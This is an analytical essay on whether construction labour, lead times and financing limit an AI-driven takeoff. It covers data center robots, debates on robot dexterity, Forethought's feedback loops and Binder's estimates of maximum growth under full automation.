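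The lenders are still cautious, but not in the way the lead-time model assumes. They release the chip money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment that secures the debt arrives, without waiting for evidence of profit. They also charge for risk, asking 8.5% interest on debt without Broadcom's guarantee, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. The difference is the most the guarantee could be worth, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. On $24 billion, it comes to $660 million a year, which Anthropic could afford many times over.

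Investors also don't have to wait for each new data center to see returns, because they can track AI companies' revenue every month while it is being built. OpenAI's revenue tripled in a year, from an annual rate of $13 billion to more than $40 billion in August 2026, and Anthropic's reportedly reached $65 billion at the end of July (You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*). Current revenue is weaker evidence about whether a system ten times larger will pay for itself.

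The same contracts could quickly bring caution back. Anthropic has promised at least $475 billion to cloud companies, much of it payable whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can leave at short notice. In June, it had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If demand fell, lenders would probably start waiting for returns again, and Epoch AI's model would fit the next few years better than it has fit 2026. The cloud companies are less able than they once were to make up the shortfall in funding. Five of them owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In June, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* showed their combined investment on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

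### Early permits and crash programs

Epoch AI's essay gives two more reasons its forecast might be wrong. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay for a crash program, which the essay calls an "AI Manhattan Project".

Early permits could matter a great deal. OpenAI had already reached the scale of very large data centers in 2025, where the lead time is two to three years, and between that scale and a trillion dollars, only the need for a new fab lengthens it. If a chipmaker already had its site and permits, a fab would take about as long as a large data center, and the lead time would stop growing. TSMC's planned fab in Tainan suggests this is possible where suppliers and crews are in place.

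But the two to three years that the table allows for a large power plant now look too short, given the wait for turbines.

A government that paid for a crash program would not have to wait for returns. In the simple model above, a single round of spending brings a trillion dollars of compute in 2032 instead of 2035. The government could also waive permits, but it would still need turbines, chipmaking tools and experienced crews. Epoch AI says there is little evidence on how far extra money can shorten the waits for these.

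A research-led takeoff might remove most of the delay caused by investors' caution, but the physical lead times would remain. If AI systems were visibly improving month by month, few investors would wait for the last data center to pay for itself before funding another.

### GATE, a model with costs in place of delays

Economists more often assume that fast expansion is expensive than that expansion is slow. *GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's growth model, which takes this approach. In the model, investment in chips, fabs, data centers and research raises effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. This raises output, part of which pays for more compute. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest at each moment to maximize the value of households' consumption over time.

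The planner faces adjustment costs, an extra charge for adding capital quickly. Economists usually assume that this charge rises with the square of the pace, so doubling the pace quadruples the charge. A planner who expects enormous gains will pay it. But paying more cannot remove a serial delay, in which one step must wait for another. Installers cannot connect a chipmaking tool until the cleanroom around it exists, however much they are paid.

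Epoch AI's lead-time essay reports that investing $25 trillion in AI immediately is optimal in the GATE model, a result the essay calls dubious. That is nearly a quarter of a year's world output and about 25 times the industry's actual rate of investment in 2026. Users can raise the model's adjustment costs until the spending is spread over many years, but the result then mostly reflects the costs they chose, because GATE does not include construction times for fabs or power plants.

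GATE also has an optional setting in which the planner does not know how much compute will be needed for automation and learns from results. Epoch AI expects investment to be slower in this setting than in the standard version, where the planner foresees everything. This makes the planner more like the investors in the lead-time essay, though it still does not face their long wait for each result.

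The model does not separate manual tasks from cognitive ones, which is a more basic gap for studying construction labor. It treats the tasks in the economy as a single range that AI takes over as compute grows, so it cannot represent a world in which AI automates research years before it automates pipefitting.

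## Which construction tasks machines can take over

Premise 4 of the construction argument is that machines will take over the skilled trades later than research. Moravec's paradox makes that order plausible for whole occupations, but each trade consists of many tasks. An electrician reads drawings, marks floors, drills, carries equipment, pulls cable, tightens connections and hunts for faults. By late 2026, machines were doing some of these tasks on real sites and had barely started on the rest.

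### Binder's breakdown of the labor

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, rejects premise 4. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, and that building the robots would be fairly easy. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate with them today. Machines can therefore do skilled physical work under competent control, but they have lacked a cheap controller.

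Binder also worked out which tasks a growing, fully automated economy would need. Binder starts with the US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, then replaces the workers with robots and chips and has the economy make only what it needs to expand. Waiters, doctors and lawyers drop out, and most of what remains is construction, machinery, electrical equipment and other heavy industry. O*NET, a US government database, lists the activities in each remaining occupation. Binder weights the activities by how many people do them and sorts them by what a machine would need to perform them.

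| Kind of task | Share of labor | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary without human workers, or possible for a remote worker | More than half | No body |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | Sensors and controls on the existing machine |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% | Fixed sensors, or a drone or small robot to carry them |
| Movement and handwork | 33% | Arms, grippers or special-purpose machines |

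Half of the handwork takes place in factories, where engineers can arrange the surroundings to suit a robot. Another 32% is field work, mostly outdoors, where the ground, the weather and the task keep changing. Maintenance and repair workers, who also install much new equipment, do the remaining 18%, or about 6% of all the labor. Binder expects this part to be the hardest to automate, because no two breakdowns are alike and the worker often has to reach into a cramped space that others have already filled.

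The figure of more than half doesn't apply to a building site because it covers all of heavy industry, including the clerks, engineers and supervisors who do much of the paperwork and coordination. Electricians and pipefitters spend far more of their day on handwork. Binder also acknowledges not grading construction tasks one by one.

Which kind of AI comes first is a bigger question. Binder's argument starts from an AI that can do all remote work, including real-time control and spatial reasoning, and Binder thinks AI is unlikely to master programming and paperwork without also learning to run machines. But a research-led takeoff needs only an AI that is good at AI research. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks, and nothing comparable is true of robots on building sites. Premise 4 could therefore hold for some years even if Binder is right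 about later AI.

### What machines do on sites now

| Data center task | Stage by late 2026 | Work that people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwork | Early commercial use | Driving trucks, detailed digging, handling exceptions |
| Steel frame | Trials | Catching, aligning and bolting beams |
| Layout and floor drilling | Commercial use for layout, large pilots for drilling | Setting up the robots, checking, awkward spots |
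| Conduit | Commercial tools for marking and drilling | Bending, hanging and joining the conduit |
| Pulling and connecting cable | Research, plus powered and remote-controlled tools | Nearly everything |
| Pipe welding | Commercial machines that make the weld itself | Cutting, fitting and aligning the pipe |
| Commissioning | Commercial use and pilots of patrol robots | Running tests and fixing faults |

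Automation has advanced fastest in **groundwork**. In August 2026, Bedrock Robotics, founded by former engineers of the robotaxi firm Waymo, put excavators with nobody in the cab to work in Texas and Nevada. They do rough digging, such as clearing earth and preparing for foundations, and call for human help when they get stuck, according to *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026). A year earlier, the machines still worked under supervision and had moved 65,000 cubic yards at one factory site, loading trucks that people drove (Robotics & Automation News, 2025).

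Bedrock says its machines are approaching human productivity. However, according to The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage*, the volumes Bedrock has announced, such as 1.2 million cubic yards on one project, are the sizes of the jobs, not the amounts its machines dug. Thibault (2026) reports in *Bedrock Robotics digs up $600M in new funding* that investors still gave the company another $600 million in October.

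Pile-driving robots, which hammer in the steel posts that hold up solar panels, have been on the market for longer, and their output on site can differ widely from the maker's estimate. In 2023 Built Robotics estimated that its machine and a two-person crew could drive 300 piles a day, compared with 100 for a conventional crew, according to pv magazine (2023). In 2026 ten of the company's machines were driving nearly 1,000 piles a day at a solar farm for Meta's Hyperion data center (Ticong (2026), in *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots*). If that is the combined output of all ten, each machine drives about 100 a day, no more than the conventional crew. The robots may still save labor if a few people can look after all ten.

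Contractors seem to find solar construction robots worth paying for. The solar builder Blattner signed a three-year agreement to use dozens of robots from Built Robotics (RoboticsTomorrow, *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction*, 2025). MasTec, another large contractor, will use a different company's robots across its solar sites (Thibault, *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects*, 2026).

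Solar farms also have the best-documented gain in output per worker. The electrical contractor Rosendin developed a robot that carries 100-pound panels to the racks and lifts them into place. Two people working with it install 350 to 400 panels a shift, three times as many as three or four people manage by hand, according to EC&M's *How Cobots Are Changing Electrical Job Sites* (2025). That is about five times as many per person. The robot sets each panel within half an inch of its position, but the crew still guides it in, fastens it and connects the wires, Western Builder reports.

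Steel has changed less. Fabrication shops cut and drill the frame before it arrives, so the work left on site is mostly ironworkers catching hanging beams, lining them up and bolting them. The Construction Index's *Japanese robots to work on high-rise buildings* (2018) reported that the Japanese contractor Shimizu planned to use robots to weld steel columns, move materials and fit ceiling boards on an Osaka high-rise. MarketScale's *Robots Replace Humans on Construction Sites During Japanese Worker Shortage* reported that the robots could handle about 1% of construction duties, and that reaching even 10% might cost too much.

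Eight years later, Shimizu is testing a humanoid robot at the site of what will be Japan's tallest building. The robot walks a set route at one meter per second with a camera (Quirke, *Japan’s Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site*, 2026). The company is also testing robot arms that learn to paint by imitating workers, according to DECN's *Shimizu Corp. to Full-Scale Implementation of Physical AI* (2026).

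**Drilling and layout** are the tasks where robots have done the most inside data centers. Builders bolt the racks to the concrete floor, which takes thousands of accurately placed holes. DEWALT, a toolmaker, and August Robotics built a wheeled robot that reads the hole positions from the building's digital plans. By January 2026, twelve of these robots had drilled 108,000 holes and placed 99.97% of them correctly. Four robots finish in seven to nine days the drilling that takes people eight or nine weeks, at about $20 a hole instead of more than $60 (Oitzman, *9 weeks to 9 days*, 2026). A small hole takes the robot 80 seconds (Construction Executive, *DEWALT Unveils New Drilling Robot Designed for Data Centers*, 2026).

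These figures are the makers' own, from a pilot with one large technology company. Fast Company Middle East reported that DPR Construction, the largest data center contractor in the United States, planned to spend 2026 testing the robot.

The drilling pilot also suggests that robots can save a lot of time while saving little labor. DEWALT says its robots saved 21,000 hours of labor in six months, or about ten person-years. If those hours came from the pilot's ten data centers, each saved one person-year. A 100 MW building needs about 500 person-years by CSIS's estimate, so the saving is 0.2%. The same pilot cut a total of 80 weeks from the ten schedules, or eight weeks each on average, according to Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations*, because racks, cable trays and cooling pipes can't be installed until the holes are drilled. Finishing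 a 100 MW building eight weeks sooner would save about $60 million in value that its computers would otherwise lose while sitting idle. However, a builder could have saved some of those weeks by hiring more drilling crews.

Robots help prepare for the installation of conduit, the pipe that protects cables, but people still bend, hang and join it. Hilti and Fischer sell robots that drill ceilings for the hangers, which otherwise takes hours of overhead work. A printing robot from HP marks conduit paths and box positions on the floor. It cut layout labor by 70% on one hospital project, according to Electrical Contractor.

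**Pipe welding** has been partly automatic for decades. In chip factories, welders clamp a device around a tube, and it carries the electrode around the joint at a steady speed, which makes a cleaner weld than welding by hand. The welder still cuts the tubes, lines them up, sets the machine and inspects the result. On a crowded pipe rack, lining up the tubes takes much of the time.

**Commissioning** is mostly measurement and judgment, so much of it falls into Binder's easier categories. Software can run a test sequence and read thousands of sensors at once, but a person must still replace a failed valve. Robots have so far taken on the simpler job of visual inspection. Boston Dynamics says that customers using its four-legged robot with FieldAI's software cut inspection and documentation time by more than 90%. The British contractor McLaren is putting similar robots on its sites (Stanton,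 2026, *McLaren Construction deploys autonomous robots on its sites*).

The few humanoids on live sites do the same kind of work. Another British contractor, Tilbury Douglas, has one that takes photographs and writes reports, and expects it to save about 40 hours a month, or one person's working week (Pattanaik (2026), in *Tilbury Douglas deploys humanoid robot on construction site*). Researchers at Syracuse University have shown a humanoid reproducing 30 construction skills after watching workers, but a research demonstration is weak evidence that it could repeat them all day on a muddy floor.

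Surveys can make robot adoption look faster than it is because they count contractors that have only run pilots. In a survey by the research firm BuiltWorlds, the share of contractors using robots on site in some capacity rose from 29% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, according to Contractor. But Construction Dive's *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (2026) reports that actual use in the same survey grew by 45%, while the group that had only run pilots nearly tripled. A 45% rise from 29% reaches 42%, so at least 37% of the contractors surveyed in 2026 have probably only tried a robot. Many of them may stop there. Bricks & Bytes' *Why Most Robotics Pilots Die on the Jobsite* describes a report by construction investors that uses the term "innovation tourism" for pilots run so that an executive can say the firm tried robots.

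### Why cable is so hard

Robots have made the least progress on pulling and connecting cable, which occupies electricians, the scarcest trade. To pull cable through conduit, electricians thread a line through, attach the cables and draw them in with a winch, while others feed the cables at one end and watch that they don't jam. They then strip each end, fit a metal lug, bolt it down inside a cabinet at the correct tightness, label it and test it. *A New Look at Designing Electrical Construction Processes* (2023) mapped these steps on data center sites. It found that other industries have automated several of them and proposed a process for combining those steps, which has not yet been put into practice.

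Winches already do the heavy pulling, but the cable itself is hard for a machine to handle. A steel beam keeps one shape, so six numbers are enough to give its position and angle. A cable can bend anywhere along its length, and pushing one end moves the rest. Heavy power cable also springs back when bent.

Car factories have faced the same problem for decades with wire harnesses, the bundles of wiring inside a vehicle. Machines cut, strip, crimp, splice and tape the wires, but Binder found none that routes a whole harness. ULC Technologies and the New York utility Con Edison have developed a machine that splices cables, according to The Robot Report. In both industries, joining cables has been easier to automate than getting them into place, though joining looks like the more skilled task.

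Meta is testing robot arms in its running data centers to make network connections and restart servers. This is a useful test because the cables there are light, end in standard plugs and run between identical racks. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports one worker's fear that the robots could replace 80% of the people, but ServerNews' *Meta внедряет роботов в ЦОД для замены людей* (2026) describes progress so far as very slow. If plugging in a network cable is still hard for robots, they probably won't be able to connect a stiff power cable inside a switchgear cabinet for some time.

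Closed spaces are a second difficulty. An electrician often reaches behind a panel and starts a bolt without seeing it, but today's robot grippers have almost no sense of touch. A mobile robot would also need a way to clamp itself in place, because a person braced against something solid can push about three times as hard as one standing free.

Robots would struggle most in old buildings, where the pipes are rarely exactly where the drawings show them. Most AI data centers are new, but the fastest projects so far, including Colossus 1, converted existing buildings.

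### Brooks and Binder on hands

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots since the 1970s and whose current company makes wheeled machines for warehouses, thinks that robots are much further from human dexterity than investors believe. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticizes companies such as Figure and Tesla, which plan to train humanoid robots largely on videos of people using their hands.

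The companies reason that because machine learning on huge datasets solved speech recognition, image labeling and language, it should also solve dexterity. Brooks replies that each of those successes started from data that people had already learned to record in the right form. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Cameras captured what an eye needs, and the image-labeling networks copied parts of animal vision. Writing had turned language into symbols. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch, so videos of hands leave out much of what the hands are doing.

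Human dexterity depends heavily on touch. The smooth skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, dropped matches and took about four times as long. The roboticist Rodney Brooks concludes that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away.

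Binder accepts most of this about hands but thinks it matters little for production. Amputees farm, weld and work in construction with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. Their success suggests that intelligence can make up for a crude gripper. Engineers can also bolt a drill or welding torch directly to a machine's arm, so the machine doesn't need to hold the tool as a person does.

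A woman whose fingertips had been numbed could still light a match, but much more slowly, which supports both optimism and doubt about robots with a poor sense of touch. A robot that took four times as long as an electrician but worked all 168 hours of the week would do about as much work as an electrician on a 40-hour week. Reliability is a bigger worry than speed. A badly tightened power connection overheats once the computers draw current, and a robot that gets one in a hundred wrong could cost more in inspection than it saves in wages.

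Results since the essay somewhat weaken Brooks's case. Brooks had pointed to 15 everyday tasks, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out, that the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed as an Olympics for humanoid robots. Within months, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them with cameras and simple grippers. Holson then published a harder list, which robots have yet to complete. None of these tasks resembles wiring a cabinet by feel, but the demonstrations suggest that touch is necessary for fewer tasks than Brooks thought.

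The two positions are largely compatible. Brooks doubts that a single humanoid robot will soon do everything people do. Binder's argument requires only a collection of machines that together cover most of the work, and he guesses that an AI that had to automate everything today would fail at a few percent of tasks. These include blind work and routing cable, which are much more common in a data center than in heavy industry as a whole.

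### Designing the work around the robot

Builders can also change a job so that it needs less dexterity, for example by designing equipment for machines to connect. Offshore oil companies already do this, because remote-controlled submersibles have to join pipes and cables on the seabed at depths divers can't reach. In a data center, guide pins could steer a power module into position, and large plugs could replace bolted lugs. Open trays could replace conduit, so that a machine could lay cable in from above instead of threading it through.

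People would still have to unload and place the modules, run the cables from the substation and deal with whatever didn't fit. Manufacturers would also have to design plugs that carry thousands of amps without overheating, get testing laboratories to certify them and persuade inspectors to accept them. A campus that ordered its electrical equipment before a takeoff began would get the old designs, so the saving would come in the next round of building at the earliest.

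**Moving work into factories** needs less invention. Some builders already buy complete electrical rooms as tested modules, as at Vineland. In Binder's terms, this turns installation, the hardest kind of handwork to automate, into factory work, the easiest. A robot arm can make the same joint a thousand times at one bench. Programming the arm and fitting it into a production line has usually cost several times as much as the arm itself, but capable AI could do much of that work.

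The solar company Charge Robotics sets up a portable factory beside a solar farm, where robots assemble 40-foot sections weighing about 800 pounds and a robotic vehicle carries each one to its place. According to MIT News, the system automates all of the mechanical installation except driving the piles. Electricians still have to connect the sections. Similarly, a data center built from modules still needs workers to join the modules, connect the cables that feed them, and test the whole system. Having fewer joints reduces the number of electricians needed on site, but each joint may have to connect modules built in different factories.

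### Licenses and safety rules

State licensing rules for electricians barely affect a robot that drills holes or lifts panels, because it counts as a tool. But if a robot connected cables on its own, a licensed person would have to answer for the result. Many states limit how many apprentices one electrician may supervise. If they applied a similar limit to robots, the number of electricians would still limit the work even after robots became good at it.

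Safety rules matter most where a site is crowded. Bedrock's excavators work on open ground with few people nearby, but they still have to react when a water truck drives up. Rosendin's solar robots stop when something gets in their way, and workers have an emergency button. Shimizu used its 2018 robots only at night. During the fit-out of a large data center, thousands of people may be working indoors, with less room to keep them away from machines.

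Full-size walking robots keep their balance by driving powerful motors hard whenever they start to tip, and Brooks considers them unsafe to stand near when they fall. Wheeled robots avoid most of this danger, but they have trouble with stairs, trenches and cables on the floor.

### How much labor robots could save before general robots exist

CSIS divides data center labor by trade, not by task, so any estimate of the total time machines could save is a guess. Suppose that rough digging, layout, drilling, carrying and documentation take 15–25% of skilled hours, and that machines like those now on sale save 50–70% of that time, in line with the better results above. They would save about 8–18% of all skilled hours, and the same workforce could build 9–22% more.

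Factories could cut on-site hours by more than that. If prefabrication moved a third of the remaining hours off site, on-site crews would need only 55–62% of today's hours per gigawatt. Tripling construction from 10 to 30 GW a year would then take 1.6 to 1.9 times as many people on site instead of three times as many. The factories would need workers too, but a person can learn one repeated task much faster than a whole trade.

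Electricians would probably gain less than these averages. The machines on sale mainly replace equipment operators, surveyors and laborers, and they do some of an electrician's preparation work but don't install the cable. A jump to 30 GW would require 18,000 to 80,000 extra electricians, and a 10% saving on the whole job would reduce that number by only about 3,000 to 12,000.

Advice from AI might help electricians sooner than robots do. Someone with a few weeks of training could pull and label cable while an AI watched through a camera, explained the next step and caught mistakes. The licensed electrician would then make and check the final connections. The only new hardware needed would be a phone or a headset. How much more work the same number of electricians could complete would depend partly on how many such helpers a state allowed each one to supervise.

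## How automated construction would feed back into computing capacity

If machines took over construction work, they could build more fabs, power plants and data centers, and the extra compute could improve the AI that runs the machines. This is the chip production loop, the only one of the three feedback loops that needs construction. How much it could add to a takeoff depends on how long each round takes and how much of the work people still have to do.

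### Delays and odds for the three loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the feedback loops by their delays. The software loop has the shortest delay, because training a new model takes about three months and improvements made after training arrive even sooner. Better chip technology takes longer to have an effect, because manufacturers need months to bring a new design or process into their factories and many more months to produce a significant number of chips. Expanding chip production takes years because it requires building fabs.

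Forethought also estimates the chance that each loop accelerates, meaning that each doubling comes faster than the one before.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance together with the faster loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years | 80% | 90% |

Forethought calls these numbers very rough. It assumes that AI already does all the work in the loop and that neither regulation nor war interferes.

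The slowest feedback loop is also the most likely to accelerate. Its delay mostly affects how long the first doubling takes. Whether later doublings get shorter depends on d, the number of times output doubles when the input doubles. If the output of one round becomes the input of the next, each doubling takes 2^(1 − d) times as long as the one before. With d at 1.2, each takes 13% less time than the last, and the eleventh takes a quarter as long as the first. With d at 0.8, the eleventh takes four times as long as the first.

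For software, Forethought's best estimate of d is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so the loop could easily speed up or slow down. For chip technology, each past doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Forethought expects a lower figure in future because AI would at first speed up only the thinking part of that research and chips are getting closer to physical limits.

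Chip production can grow without new ideas. Twice as many robots and factories can build twice as much, so d starts at 1, and any improvement in the robots pushes it higher. Scarce raw materials would pull it down, though innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. Using growth theory, the economists Trammell and Korinek similarly find that machines able to make more machines would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not.

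The 80% is the chance that the loop accelerates once robots can do every job in it. It doesn't account for the chance that robots never reach that point, or for how long they might take to reach it.

### Three ways the loops could unfold

In Forethought's gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough to make progress accelerate. Growth starts at about the pace of 2020–2024, speeds up as robots build more, and ends with capacity doubling in months or less. In the bumpy scenario, AI makes its own software roughly a thousand times more efficient in a short burst that then fades, and slower feedback loops take over later. In the rapid scenario, the burst makes software at least a million times more efficient and yields technology that speeds up fab construction before the burst ends.

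Construction sets the pace of the takeoff in the first two scenarios and hardly matters in the third. If research with fixed compute has a low ceiling, the gradual scenario would be the most likely of the three, because new ideas get harder to find and the burst of progress would probably fade long before it reached a thousandfold gain.

The gradual scenario would also favor different countries. The software loop depends on AI chips, and the United States holds most of the world's AI chips. Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to be much more involved in a takeoff that depends on industry, because they can expand industry quickly and regulate it lightly.

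### AI directing human workers

The first step may be for AI to direct human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Forethought labels a rough research note, describes workers carrying phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch each of them and give advice in real time. The AI would also reorganize factories and coordinate many crews on one project. This doesn't require better robots, so it could begin as soon as AI can do the planning.

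Forethought thinks this stage could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three factors.

- Better workers would give a factor of 2. Studies of individual firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better organization would give a factor of 3, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
- More workers would give another factor of 2, if enough office workers switched to manual jobs.

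The evidence for these inputs is weak. Some top firms are productive because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the first two factors partly counts the same advantage twice. Others have better machines or can charge higher prices, advantages that advice through a headset can't provide. The third factor is a guess, and doubling the number of workers doubles output only if the supply of cranes and steel also doubles.

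If each factor delivered only half of its expected gain, the factors would be 1.5, 2 and 1.5, and output would rise 4.5-fold. That would still be enough site labor to take US data center construction from 10 to 30 GW a year. The waits for turbines, transformers and EUV machines would shrink only as far as AI direction also raised output at the factories that make them.

The gain also happens only once. After that, people are working about as well as they can, and further growth needs machines that replace them.

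### Robots that build robots

Forethought's second stage is a set of factories that can together make all of their own parts, including the robots that staff them. One factory would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would copy itself. Most of the machines would not look human.

Forethought estimates the doubling time of such a system in two ways. The first uses the capital that factories already have. In 2022, US manufacturers held about two dollars of buildings and equipment for every dollar of value they added. If they turned all of that value into more factories, their capital would double in about two years. The calculation ignores wages, roughly half the cost, but automated factories would also run at night. Forethought then guesses that control by very capable AI could raise output two- to fourfold, which would cut the doubling time to a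 year or less.

The second estimate starts from what a humanoid robot could earn. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and matches the best workers would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner expects to use the factory for a decade, and a robot population that doubled every five months would need new factories almost at once. Forethought therefore lengthens the doubling time to one to two years, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price. Forethought is less confident in this estimate than in the first.

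The estimate of "about a year" is less settled than it may sound, since the end of Forethought's note describes the likely first doublings as taking "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

Robots could also take years to become numerous even with a short doubling time, because few exist to begin with. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Forethought wrote the note. If that number doubled every year, it would take more than six and a half years to reach 10 million, which is more than the 6.4 million Americans who work in construction and extraction. Growth would be faster if carmakers converted their plants. Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years, because robots use much the same parts as cars.

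The doubling time should shorten as production grows. In most industries with good data, cost halves after one to ten doublings of production, and Forethought guesses one to five for robots. When robots cost half as much to make, they multiply twice as fast. But equipment that gets cheaper more slowly would hold back everything that depends on it. A likely example is a chipmaking tool that only one company knows how to build.

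### Binder's maximum growth rate

Binder's estimate uses far more data. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the longer series behind the essay on industrial labor, Binder works from the 2017 US input-output tables, which split the economy into 398 sectors. Other government data show how much equipment each sector uses and how fast it wears out. Binder then imagines that people consume nothing and sectors reinvest everything they make. In each sector, a year's output has to cover three uses:

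output = materials that all sectors use up + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × equipment in use

Here g is the growth rate, and "equipment" includes buildings. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the largest g at which all sectors can grow together.

Suppose an economy has one sector, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of repairs, leaving 45 cents to invest. If producing that dollar takes 75 cents' worth of equipment, the economy grows at a rate of 45/75, or 0.6 a year, and doubles in ln(2)/0.6, or about 1.2 years.

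Using the real tables, Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.61 a year if robots and AI replace all workers for free. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and new factories are of little use without workers to staff them.

Binder then adds costs one at a time, so each row of the table includes the costs in the rows above it. The entries are doubling times in years.

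| Cost added | Plants run as they do today | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None, with free labor | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and chips to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Consumption of about half the surplus | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The cost of robots matters less than energy. Binder assumes each robot costs $30,000, and if both robots and the computing to run them cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the first column of the table's second row rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Oil would run short after the economy had grown about fourfold. With plants running around the clock, switching entirely to solar power and batteries would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years.

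Construction's share of output in this economy rises from about 5% today to almost 20%, the largest of any sector, and machinery's share rises from 1% to 17%. Buildings and other structures make up about half of all the capital. If robots learned to run factories but not to build them, the calculation would fail for its largest sector.

The result is a maximum that assumes full automation. The Effective Altruism Forum user who shared Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but contains "very little about its likelihood". The tables also assume that money can expand any industry, and they don't include the time a second company would need to learn to build EUV machines.

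### How much building time slows the growth

Binder measures a delay as the average wait between paying for a piece of equipment and using it. Because builders buy materials gradually, the wait is about half the construction time. Binder expects robot crews to finish a factory in three to six months, citing Tesla's Shanghai car plant, which took 168 days. That seems optimistic for fabs, which have taken an average of 22 months from the start of construction to the start of production. But even if all structures took four years to build, for an average wait of two years, Binder's fully automated economy would double every 1.4 years instead of every 0.9.

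A simpler model shows why the effect is so mild, and when it stops being mild. This is an illustration, with one delay for all equipment. Let a be the growth rate without delays and T the building time, here the full wait before any new equipment works. The equipment that enters service today comes from the output of T years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT). The actual growth rate g therefore solves

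g = a × e^(−gT)

For an economy that would double every year without delays, a is ln(2), or 0.69. At T = 0.5, g is 0.53, and at T = 2, it is 0.35. The table compares this economy with one that would double every three months.

| Building time | Doubling time, if one year without delays | Doubling time, if three months without delays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 0.25 years |
| 6 months | 1.3 years | 0.5 years |
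| 1 year | 1.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 1 year |

A two-year wait doubles the slower economy's doubling time and quadruples the faster one's. Building time therefore modestly slows the first round of automation, but becomes the main limit once better robots have sped up everything else.

### The first few years

The maximum rate applies only to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings. Today's economy mostly serves consumers, so Binder also modeled the transition. In that model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. It grows slowly at first because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment for each dollar of output.

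Doubling US electricity supply in four years would be extremely fast. US electricity use averages roughly 470 GW, so it would mean adding almost 120 GW of average supply a year, about twice what China added in 2025 and twelve times what the United States did. Binder's model does not include permit hearings or supply limits such as a turbine maker being sold out until 2031.

Binder expects demand for human workers to rise during these years. Investors would compete for machinery and construction crews, the prices of physical goods would go up, and more people might work in factories than before. Demand for electricians would therefore peak while companies were building the machines meant to replace them, and the shortage of skilled tradespeople could be worse in the first years of an industrial explosion than it is now.

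Automation might not make compute grow much faster at first. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured. If an automated economy doubled its output of chips and data centers every year, and chips kept becoming about 1.35 times as efficient each year, compute would grow 2.7-fold a year.

Today's growth, though, comes from AI companies taking a larger share of an economy that grows about 3% a year, and their share can't keep rising this fast for long. If the industry invests $1 trillion in 2027 and raises that by 70% a year, its annual investment will reach about $11 trillion in four and a half years, or about a tenth of what the world now produces in a year. Automated construction would matter most after that, when compute could otherwise grow little faster than the economy and chip efficiency allow. It could matter earlier for a single company if it shortened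 the lead times that led Epoch AI to forecast slower growth.

### When some of the work stays human

Robots might learn most construction tasks but never learn the rest. Suppose people still had to do a tenth of the labor in every building. Once robots did the other nine tenths, the same number of workers could complete ten times as many buildings, but output couldn't grow beyond that without more workers. An economy that doubled every year would reach this limit in a little over three years.

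Binder makes the same calculation with one task in 20 left to automate, which allows 20-fold growth, and argues that engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then. The calculation assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining tasks. Former drivers can't wire switchgear without training, so in the short run the limit depends on how many people already know the trade.

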